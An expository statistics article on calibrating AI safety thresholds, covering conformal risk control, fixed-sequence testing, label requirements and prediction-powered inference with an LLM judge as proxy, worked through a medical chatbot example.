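# Calibrating AI risk limits with few human labels and many predicted ones

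## Risk control and the cost of true labels

Risk control is a family of statistical methods for choosing a setting of a predictive system, most often a cut-off on some score, so that the system's average loss stays below a level chosen in advance by the user. The methods treat the system as a black box and assume nothing about how good it is. They need only a sample of cases on which someone has established how bad its outputs were. Statisticians have worked on tolerance regions, sets that contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability, since the 1940s, and Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing a related technique, conformal prediction, in the late 1990s. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the modern version, extending the idea from coverage to a much wider class of losses.

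Labelling the sample is expensive for a system that produces free text, because a qualified person has to read each answer and decide whether it is acceptable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds that nobody can collect such labels beforehand for AI agents answering open-ended queries in live settings. Newer methods therefore combine a small human-labelled sample with a much larger one labelled by a model. To see how many human labels these methods save, one has to know how the procedure that uses only human labels works and how many it needs.

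### A chatbot with a threshold

Suppose a chatbot answers medical questions, and a second model gives each draft answer a safety score between 0 and 1. The chatbot releases the answer only if the score reaches a threshold, t. Otherwise it passes the question to a member of staff. Without a threshold, 5% of the chatbot's answers are unacceptable.

The loss, L, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad one output is, computed from the true label. Here L is 1 if the chatbot releases an unacceptable answer and 0 if it releases an acceptable one or withholds the answer. The risk, R(t), is the average loss at threshold t over the whole population of questions the chatbot will receive. The target level, α, is the highest risk the user will accept.

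Nobody can observe R(t). The user has n labelled cases, the calibration sample, and an unlucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. The user therefore also fixes a failure probability, δ, the allowed chance that calibration yields a threshold whose risk exceeds α. Writing t̂ for the threshold that comes out, the guarantee is

P( R(t̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over the random draw of the calibration sample. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the procedure can go wrong only "if we choose a bad calibration set", which happens with probability at most δ. Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value for δ. The risk of a chosen threshold is either below α or above it, and δ bounds how often the procedure would err over many hypothetical repetitions.

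Many users would rather control the share of failures among *released* answers, which is a different average. With the loss above, raising t can only lower the risk, but it can move the failure rate among released answers either way. If 5 of 100 released answers are bad and a stricter threshold withholds ten good ones, the rate climbs from 5% to 5.6%. Controlling this rate can also require withholding a minimum share of answers, no matter how much data is available or how good the system's score is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if the unfiltered risk μ is above the target α and a single loss can reach 1, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers. For the chatbot and a target of 1%, that is about 4%. For a 72-billion-parameter model extracting names from news text, with μ = 0.24 and a 10% target, Kotte's figure is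 15.6%.

The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but it can then be of little use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrated alarms on a language model's step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems to limit the rate of false alarms. When they allowed that rate to reach about 30%, alarms based on a purpose-built verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while alarms based on the model's own token probabilities caught around half.

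### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The labels-only procedure runs as follows.

1. Before looking at any labels, fix a list of thresholds and an order, normally from the strictest to the loosest.
2. At the first threshold, compute the average loss on the n labelled cases, and from it an upper confidence bound: a number that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. If the bound is below α, the threshold passes. Go on to the next one and do the same with the same labels.
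4. At the first threshold whose bound is not below α, stop. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, certify nothing.

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average loss. It holds for any loss between 0 and 1 but is looser than necessary when failures are rare. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the largest risk at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is at least δ. Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact bound for such losses. After 5 failures in 100 cases, with δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's bound is 15.7% and the exact bound is 9.1%.

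Suppose the user of the chatbot has 300 labelled questions and wants α = 3% with δ = 0.1. The scan might go like this:

| Threshold | Bad answers released, of 300 | Observed risk | Exact upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.3% | pass |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.2% | pass |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.1% | stop |
| 0.6 | – | – | – | not tested |

The chatbot is deployed with t = 0.8. The observed risk at t = 0.7 was little more than half the target, but 300 labels are too few to rule out a true risk of 3%.

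Running many tests on one sample ordinarily makes false conclusions more likely. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance on clinical trials that this risk grows with the number of endpoints unless the analysis adjusts for it. The standard adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 thresholds and δ = 0.1, each test would have to keep its failure probability at or below 0.001.

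Testing the thresholds in a fixed order removes the need to correct for multiple tests. The scan stops at the first refusal, so it can accept an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly accepts the first one in the order whose true risk is above α. All the thresholds before that one are safe, so accepting them is no error. The whole procedure can therefore go wrong only if that one test goes wrong, which has probability δ. This holds even if we don't know which threshold is the first unsafe one, as long as the labels were not used to set the order.

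*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) states this argument in terms of hypothesis testing, where it is called fixed sequence testing. It does not require the risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, so it also covers the failure rate among released answers. The original proof by Bates and colleagues did assume a steady fall. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) later showed that this assumption was unnecessary, because scanning with upper bounds and testing in sequence are the same procedure if the order is the same.

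Testing thresholds in a bad order wastes labels, although the guarantee still holds. This matters most for the failure rate among released answers, because few labelled cases pass a very strict threshold. Kotte scans only thresholds that at least 20 calibration answers pass. If exactly 20 pass and none are failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is still 10.9% at δ = 0.1, so a scan for a 5% target that started at such a threshold would stop at its first step.

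Badshah and colleagues instead search all pairs of two thresholds for the pair that yields the most verdicts. Their system is a judge, a language model that marks answers to factual questions as right or wrong and abstains when unsure. With a 20% error target on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, one judge gave verdicts on 82% of cases when each pair had its own uncorrected bound, but on only 5% with the Bonferroni correction. They consider the correction far too strict here, since neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases, and use the uncorrected search for their main results, where the average error stayed below target. However, an average over repeated splits of the data cannot establish how often a single calibration exceeds the target, which is what δ limits.

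### Controlling the risk only on average

A different guarantee goes by the name of conformal risk control. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected risk: the average of R(t̂) over all the calibration samples one might have drawn is at most α. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule is to take the loosest threshold at which

(n/(n + 1)) × (observed average loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

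Adding 1/(n + 1) means counting the next, unseen case as a complete failure. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is still at most α, and the unseen case is as likely as any other to be the bad one, its expected loss is also at most α. This argument requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Without that, the rule can fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) fixes this by adding a margin that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is removed from the sample.

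The rule is much more permissive. With 300 labels and α = 3%, it accepts a threshold with up to 8 observed failures, while the exact bound at δ = 0.1 allows 4. However, the risk after an individual calibration may well exceed the target. If half of all calibration samples led to a risk of 1% and the other half to 5%, the expected risk would be 3% and the guarantee would hold. The paper's own test on images of gut polyps shows a similar effect. The target was a 10% share of missed pixels, and over 1,000 random splits the mean was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Unless the results were very lopsided, a large minority of splits exceeded 10%, some of them only because of noise in the validation images.

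Schirmer and colleagues ran both rules side by side. They call the high-probability guarantee stronger and prefer it when a safety violation would be serious and there are enough labels. This is reasonable advice for someone who will calibrate once and then deploy. Strictly speaking, neither guarantee implies the other, because the high-probability version doesn't limit how high the risk can be in the fraction δ of samples where the bound may fail. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two types of guarantee, with control on average over the final calibration and a high-probability statement about an earlier step.

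### How many labels certification takes

The cheapest possible case is a threshold at which the humans find no failures at all. If the true risk were α or higher, the chance of seeing n independent cases without a failure would be at most (1 − α)^n. The user may certify the threshold once that chance is no greater than δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 0.1, a target of 5% takes 45 labels, a target of 1% takes 230, and a target of 0.1% takes 2,302. The number of labels n is about 2.3/α, so a target ten times stricter needs about ten times the labels. At five minutes per label, 2,302 labels take an expert about 190 hours. Increasing confidence by cutting δ tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, only doubles the number of labels for a 1% target, to 459.

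The number of labels required depends heavily on which of the methods above is used. With Hoeffding's bound, certifying a 1% risk limit would take 11,513 clean labels. A Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds raises the exact count from 230 to 688. The expected-risk rule requires 99.

All of these counts assume a sample with no failures, but even a safe system often produces some. A chatbot with a true risk of 0.5%, half of what a 1% target allows, has only a 32% chance of getting through 230 cases without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 388 labels. A procedure's power is the probability that it certifies a setting that is in fact safe, and small samples give low power. Without any threshold, the chatbot fails 5% of the time. Suppose the user wants to show that this meets a 10% target with δ = 0.1. The user will succeed 28% of the time with 50 labels, 62% with 100 and 92%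 with 200.

Small samples lead to cautious thresholds. The upper bound on risk must include a margin for sampling error, which shrinks only with the square root of n. An observed failure rate of 5% gives an upper bound of 9.1% from 100 cases and 6.0% from 1,000. Thresholds from small samples are also unstable. If the true risk is 5%, a sample of 100 cases can easily contain 2 failures or 8. Because the scan stops at the first threshold that fails the test, one or two extra failures at a strict threshold can end it several steps early. Two teams that calibrate the same chatbot on different samples of 100 may therefore deploy quite different thresholds, both valid. Einbinder and colleagues cite both this variability and the caution as reasons for looking beyond human labels.

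In Badshah and colleagues' experiments on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the judge abstained more often when it was calibrated on fewer labels with a 15% error target. It gave verdicts on 25% of cases after calibration on 200 labelled items and on 53% after calibration on 1,500. With a 5% target, it gave almost no verdicts at either calibration size.

### Letting a model supply labels

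A proxy is a model that predicts the label or the loss in place of a human, for example a language model that labels each of the chatbot's answers as acceptable or not. The loss computed from its label is the proxy loss, L̃. The proxy's labels are used only for calibration, whereas the safety score determines whether the deployed chatbot gives an answer. A proxy is useful because, in addition to the n cases with both human and proxy labels, the user can have N more with proxy labels alone, and N can be many thousands.

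Pooling the human and proxy labels and running the scan as before can certify a risk target that the system does not meet. Suppose the proxy misses two in every five failures and never flags a good answer. For the chatbot that fails 5% of the time, the proxy labels then give a risk of 3%. With 10,000 of them, the upper bound falls to about 3.2%, and the scan wrongly certifies a target of 4%. Einbinder and colleagues tried such pooling on image classification and found that it broke the guarantee. Collecting more proxy labels makes the problem worse, because the bound moves closer to the incorrect 3% estimate.

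## Correcting the proxy's average with a few human labels

The n cases that carry both a human label and a proxy label show how far off the proxy is on average, and the user can add that amount to the proxy's average on the large unlabelled sample. The result is the prediction-powered estimate of the risk:

R̂ = (average of L̃ over the N unlabelled cases) + (average of L − L̃ over the n labelled cases).

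The proxy in the pooling example misses two in five failures, so it estimates the risk at about 3%. On the labelled cases, L − L̃ is 1 for each failure the proxy missed and 0 otherwise, so the correction averages 2%. Adding it to the proxy's estimate gives, on average, the true risk of 5%. Einbinder and colleagues use the estimate in this form for risk control. They recompute it at each threshold because the threshold determines which answers the chatbot releases, and so changes both losses.

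### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the samples one might have drawn equals the true value. Write E for that average. The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so the proxy loss has the same expected value, E[L̃], in both samples. Then

E[R̂] = E[L̃] + E[L − L̃] = E[L̃] + E[L] − E[L̃] = E[L] = R.

The proxy's average cancels whatever its value, so the proof needs no assumption about the proxy's accuracy. For example, if a broken judge flags every answer, the first average is 1 and the correction is the failure rate among the human labels minus 1. Adding the two gives an estimate equal to that failure rate.

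The proof requires that the labelled cases are a random draw from the same population as the unlabelled ones, and that nobody used the n human labels to build the proxy. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until its verdicts match those labels, the judge will make fewer errors on the labelled cases than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this double-dipping and shows that it produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. For users who have no other labels to train on, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes splitting the labels into, say, ten parts and training the proxy ten times, leaving out a different part each time. The user measures each version's errors only on the part left out of its training. This keeps the estimate unbiased and uses every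 label for both training and correction.

### How noisy the estimate is

The two averages in R̂ come from separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(R̂) = Var(L̃)/N + Var(L − L̃)/n.

With N in the thousands, the first term is small. The second replaces Var(L)/n, the variance of the average human-labelled loss. Both are divided by the same number of human labels, but the second term uses the variance of the proxy's errors instead of the variance of the losses. If the proxy is nearly always right, L − L̃ is nearly always 0, and a few labels are enough to estimate its average well.

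The errors can also vary more than the losses do. Expanding the variance gives

Var(L − L̃) = Var(L) + Var(L̃) − 2 Cov(L, L̃),

where the covariance, Cov, measures how strongly the two losses rise and fall together. When N is large, as Song and colleagues point out, the corrected estimate is less noisy than the labels-only one only if Var(L̃) is smaller than 2 Cov(L, L̃). Consider a judge that tosses a coin for each answer. Its variance is 0.25 and its covariance with the true loss is zero. For a chatbot that fails 5% of the time, the variance per label (the variance of the estimate times n) rises from 0.0475 to 0.2975. The estimate is still unbiased, but it would take more than six times as many labels to make it as precise as the labels-only average.

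### A judge that is right 94% of the time

Return to the chatbot that fails on 5% of questions when it has no threshold. Suppose the user wants to certify it as it stands, with a target of α = 8% and a failure probability of δ = 0.1. The user has n = 200 answers with human labels and N = 10,000 more with verdicts from a judge only. The judge flags 80% of the real failures (its true positive rate) and 5% of the acceptable answers (its false positive rate). In 10,000 answers one would expect:

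| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Acceptable | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the humans on 9,425 answers, or 94.25%. However, it flags 8.75% of answers as failures, and a user who trusted that figure would conclude that the chatbot misses its 8% target. More than half of the flags are false alarms because acceptable answers are so much more common than bad ones.

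The failure rate and the judge's two error rates are enough to work out all the variances, by formulas that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give for yes-or-no labels:

- Var(L) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- Var(L̃) = 0.0875 × 0.9125 = 0.0798.
- Cov(L, L̃) = 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.0875 = 0.0356, where 0.04 is the share of answers that are failures and carry a flag.
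- Var(L − L̃) = 0.0475 + 0.0798 − 2 × 0.0356 = 0.0561.

So the correction raises the variance per label from 0.0475 to 0.0561. The sampling error in the 10,000 unlabelled cases adds 0.0798 × 200/10,000 = 0.0016, for a total of 0.0577. The user would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone than from using the judge this way.

This happens even though the judge is right 94% of the time, because its errors are more common than the failures the user wants to count. The judge is wrong on 5.75% of answers, while the chatbot fails on only 5%. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the humans 95% of the time.

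### Relying on the proxy in part

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, w, that sets how strongly the estimate relies on the proxy:

R̂(w) = (average L over the n labelled cases) + w × [(average L̃ over the N unlabelled cases) − (average L̃ over the n labelled cases)].

At w = 1 this is the estimate above, and at w = 0 it is the average of the human labels. The bracket is the difference between the proxy's averages on two samples from the same population, so its expected value is zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any w that the user fixes in advance.

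The bracket adjusts for chance in which answers were labelled. Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 200 labelled answers, or 12%, but only 8.75% of the other 10,000. The labelled sample then probably contains more bad answers than usual, so the estimate should come down. At w = 1 the estimate falls by 3.25 percentage points, and at w = 0.44 it falls by 1.4 points.

To find the best weight, note that the labelled cases contribute Var(L − wL̃)/n to the variance and the unlabelled ones w² Var(L̃)/N. Adding the two and multiplying by n gives the variance per label:

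n × Var(R̂(w)) = Var(L) − 2w Cov(L, L̃) + w² Var(L̃)(1 + n/N).

This is a parabola in w. Its slope is −2 Cov(L, L̃) + 2w Var(L̃)(1 + n/N), which is zero at

w* = Cov(L, L̃) / [Var(L̃)(1 + n/N)].

For the judge, w* = 0.0356/(0.0798 × 1.02) = 0.44. Substituting w* into the parabola gives Var(L) − w* Cov(L, L̃) = 0.0475 − 0.44 × 0.0356 = 0.032. Using the judge at this weight reduces the variance by a third, although using it at full weight made the estimate worse.

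The best weight, 0.44, is approximately how much a flag from the judge raises the probability of failure. Of the answers that the judge flags, 400 in 875, or 45.7%, are failures, compared with 1.1% of those it passes. The difference is 44.6 percentage points, and the best weight is this difference reduced by 2% because N is finite. At w = 1, the estimate counts every flag as a whole failure, even though fewer than half of the flagged answers are failures. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) expresses the same idea as a regression. The unweighted estimate amounts to predicting the true loss as the proxy loss plus a constant, and the weighted estimate also fits a slope. Chen and colleagues note that when both the loss and the verdict are yes or no, no other way of using the verdict gives a smaller variance in large samples.

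The weight w can differ from w* and still reduce the variance. The parabola is symmetric around w*, so the variance returns to its labels-only level at 2w*, which is 0.87 here. Any weight between 0 and 0.87 therefore gives a lower variance than ignoring the judge. Relying fully on the judge (w = 1) helps only if w* is above one half.

### What the judge does to power

A rough calculation of power treats the estimate as normally distributed with a known variance. Write SE for the standard error, the square root of the variance of R̂(w). The user certifies the chatbot if R̂(w) + 1.282 × SE is below 8%, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.282 with probability 0.1. When the true risk is 5%, this happens with probability

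Φ( (0.08 − 0.05)/SE − 1.282 ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With human labels only, SE = √(0.0475/200) = 0.0154. The expression in the brackets is then 0.665, and the power is 75%. The same steps for other weights give:

| Weight w | Variance per label | Standard error | Labels needed for the same precision without the judge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
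| 0 (labels only) | 0.0475 | 1.54% | 200 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.0335 | 1.29% | 284 | 85% |
| 0.44 (best) | 0.0319 | 1.26% | 298 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.0341 | 1.31% | 279 | 85% |
| 1 (full reliance) | 0.0577 | 1.70% | 165 | 69% |

At the best weight, using the judge helps as much as collecting about 98 more human labels. Alternatively, the user could collect only 134 labels and keep the 75% power that 200 labels give without the judge. Relying fully on the judge is equivalent to losing 35 labels.

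These figures are useful for comparing weights, but they overstate the power a user can count on. For an 8% target, the exact binomial bound allows at most 10 failures in 200, and a chatbot with a 5% failure rate stays within that limit only 58% of the time. The normal calculation allows 12 failures, mainly because it uses the loss variance at a risk of 5% instead of the larger variance at 8%, which is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. A chatbot with a true risk of 8% would pass this more lenient rule 18% of the time, well above the 10% that δ allows. An exact guarantee needs a bound that holds for any variance.

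### Where the estimate comes from

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three co-authors introduced the name prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023, and the weighted version, PPI++, followed later that year. The formulas are much older. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that for an average, the original PPI estimate is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. PPI++ likewise matches their generalized regression estimator, with w as the regression coefficient. Survey statisticians typically have census or administrative records on everyone in a population but interviews with only a few people, and they use the records to adjust for an interview sample that happens to be unrepresentative.

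Simulation researchers call the bracket in R̂(w) a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that they add to an estimate to cancel part of its noise. Statisticians who work on missing data derived the same form of estimator by treating the human labels on the N cases as missing. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a standard estimator in that field corresponds to w = 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.98 in the example.

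The 2023 papers mostly added methods for problems other than estimating averages. They treat the predictor as a black box and extend the correction to quantities such as regression coefficients. Mozer also credits this literature with accessible software. Because a risk is an average, risk control draws on the oldest part of the method. By 1981, simulation researchers had studied the problems that can arise from estimating the weight from the same data as the average.

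### Why the weight should not come from the same labels

The best weight depends on the covariance between human and proxy losses, which the user doesn't know. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate this covariance from the n labelled cases and put it into the formula for w*. They say the resulting confidence sets "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Their proofs concern the limit as the sample grows, where the error in the estimated weight becomes negligible. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that people want the method most when labels are scarce, and they analyse it for samples of a fixed size.

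Estimating w from the labelled cases can bias the risk estimate. R̂(w) is unbiased for a fixed w because w multiplies a bracket that averages zero. If the user estimates w from the labelled cases, the weight and the bracket vary together, and their product need not average zero. In the running example, a labelled sample in which the judge happens to catch many failures gives a large estimated weight. Such a sample also tends to contain more flags than usual, so the correction lowers the risk estimate by a lot. In a sample with few caught failures, the correction tends to raise the estimate, but only slightly, because the estimated weight is small. These small increases do not offset the large decreases, so the estimate is too low on average.

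For a very large N, the formula of Mani and colleagues gives an exact bias of about −0.18 percentage points here, so the estimate averages 4.82% when the true risk is 5%. This bias is small compared with the standard error of 1.26%, but it makes the chatbot look safer than it is. It also grows with fewer labels, and would be −0.74 points with 50.

The estimated variance is also too low. The usual formula treats the estimated weight as if it were known in advance, and its result never exceeds the labels-only variance, even when the proxy is worthless. In one test, Mani and colleagues used data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labelled cases, the intervals from reused labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from human labels alone.

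Estimating the weight w from the n labels also invalidates the proof of exact bounds such as Hoeffding's, which apply to averages of independent terms. Each labelled case contributes L − wL̃, which depends on that case alone when w is fixed, but on all n labels when w is estimated.

Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, in which the user splits the labels into two halves, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This removes the bias but makes the weight noisier, because each half of the 200 labels contains only about four failures that the judge caught. The estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.21 around a best value of 0.44. Under their exact formula, the variance per label is about 0.037 instead of 0.032, which reduces the power in the normal approximation from 86% to about 82%. The two halves still depend on each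 other through the weights, so an exact bound that assumes independent cases does not apply to their average.

For an exact guarantee with a single fixed weight, the user must choose w without looking at the calibration labels. (Some tests instead update the weight as labels arrive, using only earlier cases.) The user could, for example, set aside 50 of the 200 labels to choose w, but the remaining 150 would give a power of at most 78%, barely more than ignoring the judge.

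The user can guess the weight without using any labels, and even a rough guess can work well. Suppose the user expects a 5% failure rate but underrates the judge, assuming it catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. The formula for w* then gives 0.21, less than half the best value. With the real judge, the variance per label is still only 0.036, slightly lower than with cross-fitting, and the power is 83%. Labels left over from calibrating an earlier version of the chatbot would probably support a better guess. If the user plans to scan several thresholds, each one needs its own weight, because the losses and their covariance change with the threshold. A badly chosen weight can reduce power, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as the user chose the weight before collecting the new labels.

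## Turning the corrected estimate into a guaranteed threshold

To certify a threshold with the prediction-powered estimate, the user needs an upper confidence bound computed from it. Einbinder and colleagues give two methods for this: a general method for any loss between 0 and 1, and a binary method for losses that are always 0 or 1. Either bound can replace the labels-only bound in the fixed-order scan. The guarantee has the same form, except that the probability is now over the random draw of both the labelled and the unlabelled samples.

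### Attaching unlabelled cases to labelled ones

Standard finite-sample bounds take n independent values with the same expected value. R̂ does not have this form, because it adds an average over N cases to an average over n. Einbinder and colleagues rearrange it. They cut the unlabelled sample into n blocks of N/n cases and attach one block to each labelled case:

Wᵢ = (average of L̃ over block i) + Lᵢ − L̃ᵢ.

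The average of the n values Wᵢ is exactly R̂. The values are independent because no two of them share a case. If every labelled case instead received the average over all N unlabelled cases, the n values would share a term and the bounds would not apply. When N/n is not a whole number, the user rounds it down and drops the leftover unlabelled cases.

The running example has 200 labelled answers and 10,000 unlabelled ones, so each block has 50 unlabelled answers and one labelled answer. Suppose the judge flags 4 of the 50. If the judge and the human agree on the labelled answer, W is 4/50 = 0.08. If the labelled answer is a failure the judge missed, W is 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, and if it is a false alarm, W is 0.08 − 1 = −0.92.

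W can range from −1 to 2. It can reach 2 only if the judge flags all 50 answers in a block and misses the failure attached to that block. A judge that flags 8.75% of answers will essentially never do this, but a bound that holds for any judge has to cover this case.

### What the wider range costs

W has a range of width 3, compared with 1 for the human-labelled losses. The margin in Hoeffding's bound is proportional to this width, so with 200 labels and δ = 0.1, it is 22.8 percentage points for W and 7.6 for the human-labelled losses. The user would need nine times as many labels to reduce the margin for W to 7.6 points.

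Bounds that take the observed variance into account suffer less. One of them, the empirical Bernstein bound, shows where the range matters. Bates and colleagues give it for losses between 0 and 1, and for values in a range of width c it becomes

R̂ + σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + c × 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the n values. The width c appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the middle term shrinks only as 1/√n. For the judge in the example, with 200 labels, the middle term is 4.2 points and the last term 10.5. With 4,000 labels and 200,000 unlabelled answers, they are 0.9 and 0.5. So the range dominates in small samples and matters much less in large ones.

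For finite-sample guarantees, Einbinder and colleagues recommend a tighter bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (WSR), which builds up evidence against each candidate risk by betting on the cases one at a time. In the comparison by Bates and colleagues, it clearly performed best for losses that are not binary. A wide range weakens this bound too, because the largest bet it allows is 1 divided by the width. Suppose the user wants to rule out a risk of 8%. A case with no failure multiplies the evidence by at most 1.08 when the range has width 1, but by at most 1 + 0.08/3 = 1.027 when it has width 3. The evidence has to reach 1/δ = 10. If the humans find no failures, this takes at least 30 cases with human labels alone and at least 88 with blocks, even if the judge agrees with the humans every time. Einbinder and colleagues tried rescaling W to lie between 0 and 1 and found that it made little difference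 to power.

The original 2023 paper, "Prediction-Powered Inference", bounds the two parts of R̂ separately, so it doesn't need blocks. The user splits δ into δ₁ + δ₂, computes an upper bound on the proxy's average that fails with probability at most δ₁ and an upper bound on the correction that fails with probability at most δ₂, and adds the two bounds. Einbinder and colleagues suggest that blocks may be more powerful because they don't require splitting δ. The table compares the margin between estimate and upper bound under the two methods, in percentage points, for the judge in the running example at full weight. It uses δ₁ = 0.01, δ₂ = 0.09 and the true variances instead of the observed ones.

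| Bound | Human labels only | Blocks | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, n = 200 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 17.0 |
| Empirical Bernstein, n = 200 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein, n = 4,000 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Normal approximation, n = 200 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Splitting does better in small samples because the correction L − L̃ on its own lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. Blocks do better once the variance matters more than the range, because they combine the noise from the two samples before taking a square root, whereas splitting adds two full margins. At full weight, this judge is too noisy to beat the human labels alone in any row.

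A lower proxy weight w would reduce both the variance and the range, which has width 1 + 2w. At the best weight of 0.44, the width is 1.88 and the empirical Bernstein margin with 200 labels is 9.7 points, still more than the 7.3 points without the judge. Einbinder and colleagues fix the weight at 1 by default to save labels. They also tested a version that used 200 of 2,000 labels to estimate the weight and the other 1,800 for the bound. Estimating the weight helped when the proxy was less accurate. When the proxy was very accurate, the best weight was already close to 1, and estimating it gave slightly worse results because it left fewer labels for the bound.

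### The normal approximation

The user can avoid the range by applying the normal approximation to the Wᵢ, which gives an upper bound of R̂ + 1.282 σ̂/√n for δ = 0.1. In the table, the margin of this bound with blocks is less than a sixth of the empirical Bernstein margin. However, the normal approximation guarantees a failure probability of δ only in the limit of large samples.

The upper bound is least reliable when failures are rare. If a chatbot fails on 1% of questions, a sample of 100 contains no failures 37% of the time. The observed standard deviation and the upper bound are then both zero, so the user can certify any target. A bound that is supposed to fail 10% of the time therefore fails at least 37% of the time. Correcting with a proxy does not remove the problem. If the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled answers, which is likely when the judge is good and the sample is small,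 the bound is calculated as if the judge were perfect.

In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that the normal bound often exceeded its allowed failure rate when the true risk was small, and they recommend finite-sample bounds in that case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested two-sided intervals for a model's accuracy on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, although the simulation drew accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so few were extreme. For everyday evaluation they prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an improved normal approximation, because they find the exact binomial interval too wide. Their advice suits someone who wants error bars of about the right length, but a user who has to prove that the failure probability is at most δ still needs the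 exact bound.

Estimating the proxy weight from the same labels makes the normal bound even tighter. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, this combination produced the least cautious thresholds of the methods compared. Some of the added tightness may be false precision, for the reasons Mani and colleagues give.

### Counting only the failures the judge missed

After 10 failures in 200 human-labelled answers, the exact binomial bound is 7.6%, only 2.6 points above the observed rate of 5%. The general method cannot use this bound because W is not binary. Einbinder and colleagues designed their binary method to keep the small margin.

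The correction L − L̃ takes three values: 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when human and judge agree. The binary method clips the correction by replacing −1 with 0. The clipped correction, (L − L̃)₊, is 1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, so at each threshold the number of missed failures among the n labelled cases follows a binomial distribution.

1. Count the cases that the proxy marks as failures among the N unlabelled ones, and compute the exact upper bound on their share with failure probability δ₁.
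2. Count the failures that the proxy missed among the n labelled cases, and compute the exact upper bound on their share with failure probability δ₂.
3. Add the two bounds. If the sum is below α, the threshold passes.

The chance that either bound fails is at most δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. Einbinder and colleagues advise making δ₁ much smaller than δ₂, because the large unlabelled sample can afford a stricter bound. With a typical sample from the running example, the calculation is:

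| | Observed | Allowed failure probability | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge flags | 875 of 10,000 (8.75%) | 0.01 | 9.4% |
| Failures the judge missed | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0.09 | 2.7% |
| Sum | 9.75% | 0.10 | 12.1% |

Human labels alone would give 7.6%. Most of the difference comes from clipping. Without it, false alarms would cancel out, because each one adds to the share of flagged answers and lowers the correction by the same amount. Clipping removes the second effect and leaves the first:

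E[L̃] + E[(L − L̃)₊] = R + P(L = 0 and L̃ = 1).

The binary method therefore bounds the share of answers that either the human or the judge would label a failure, which equals the risk plus the rate of false alarms. For the chatbot, this share is 5% + 4.75% = 9.75%.

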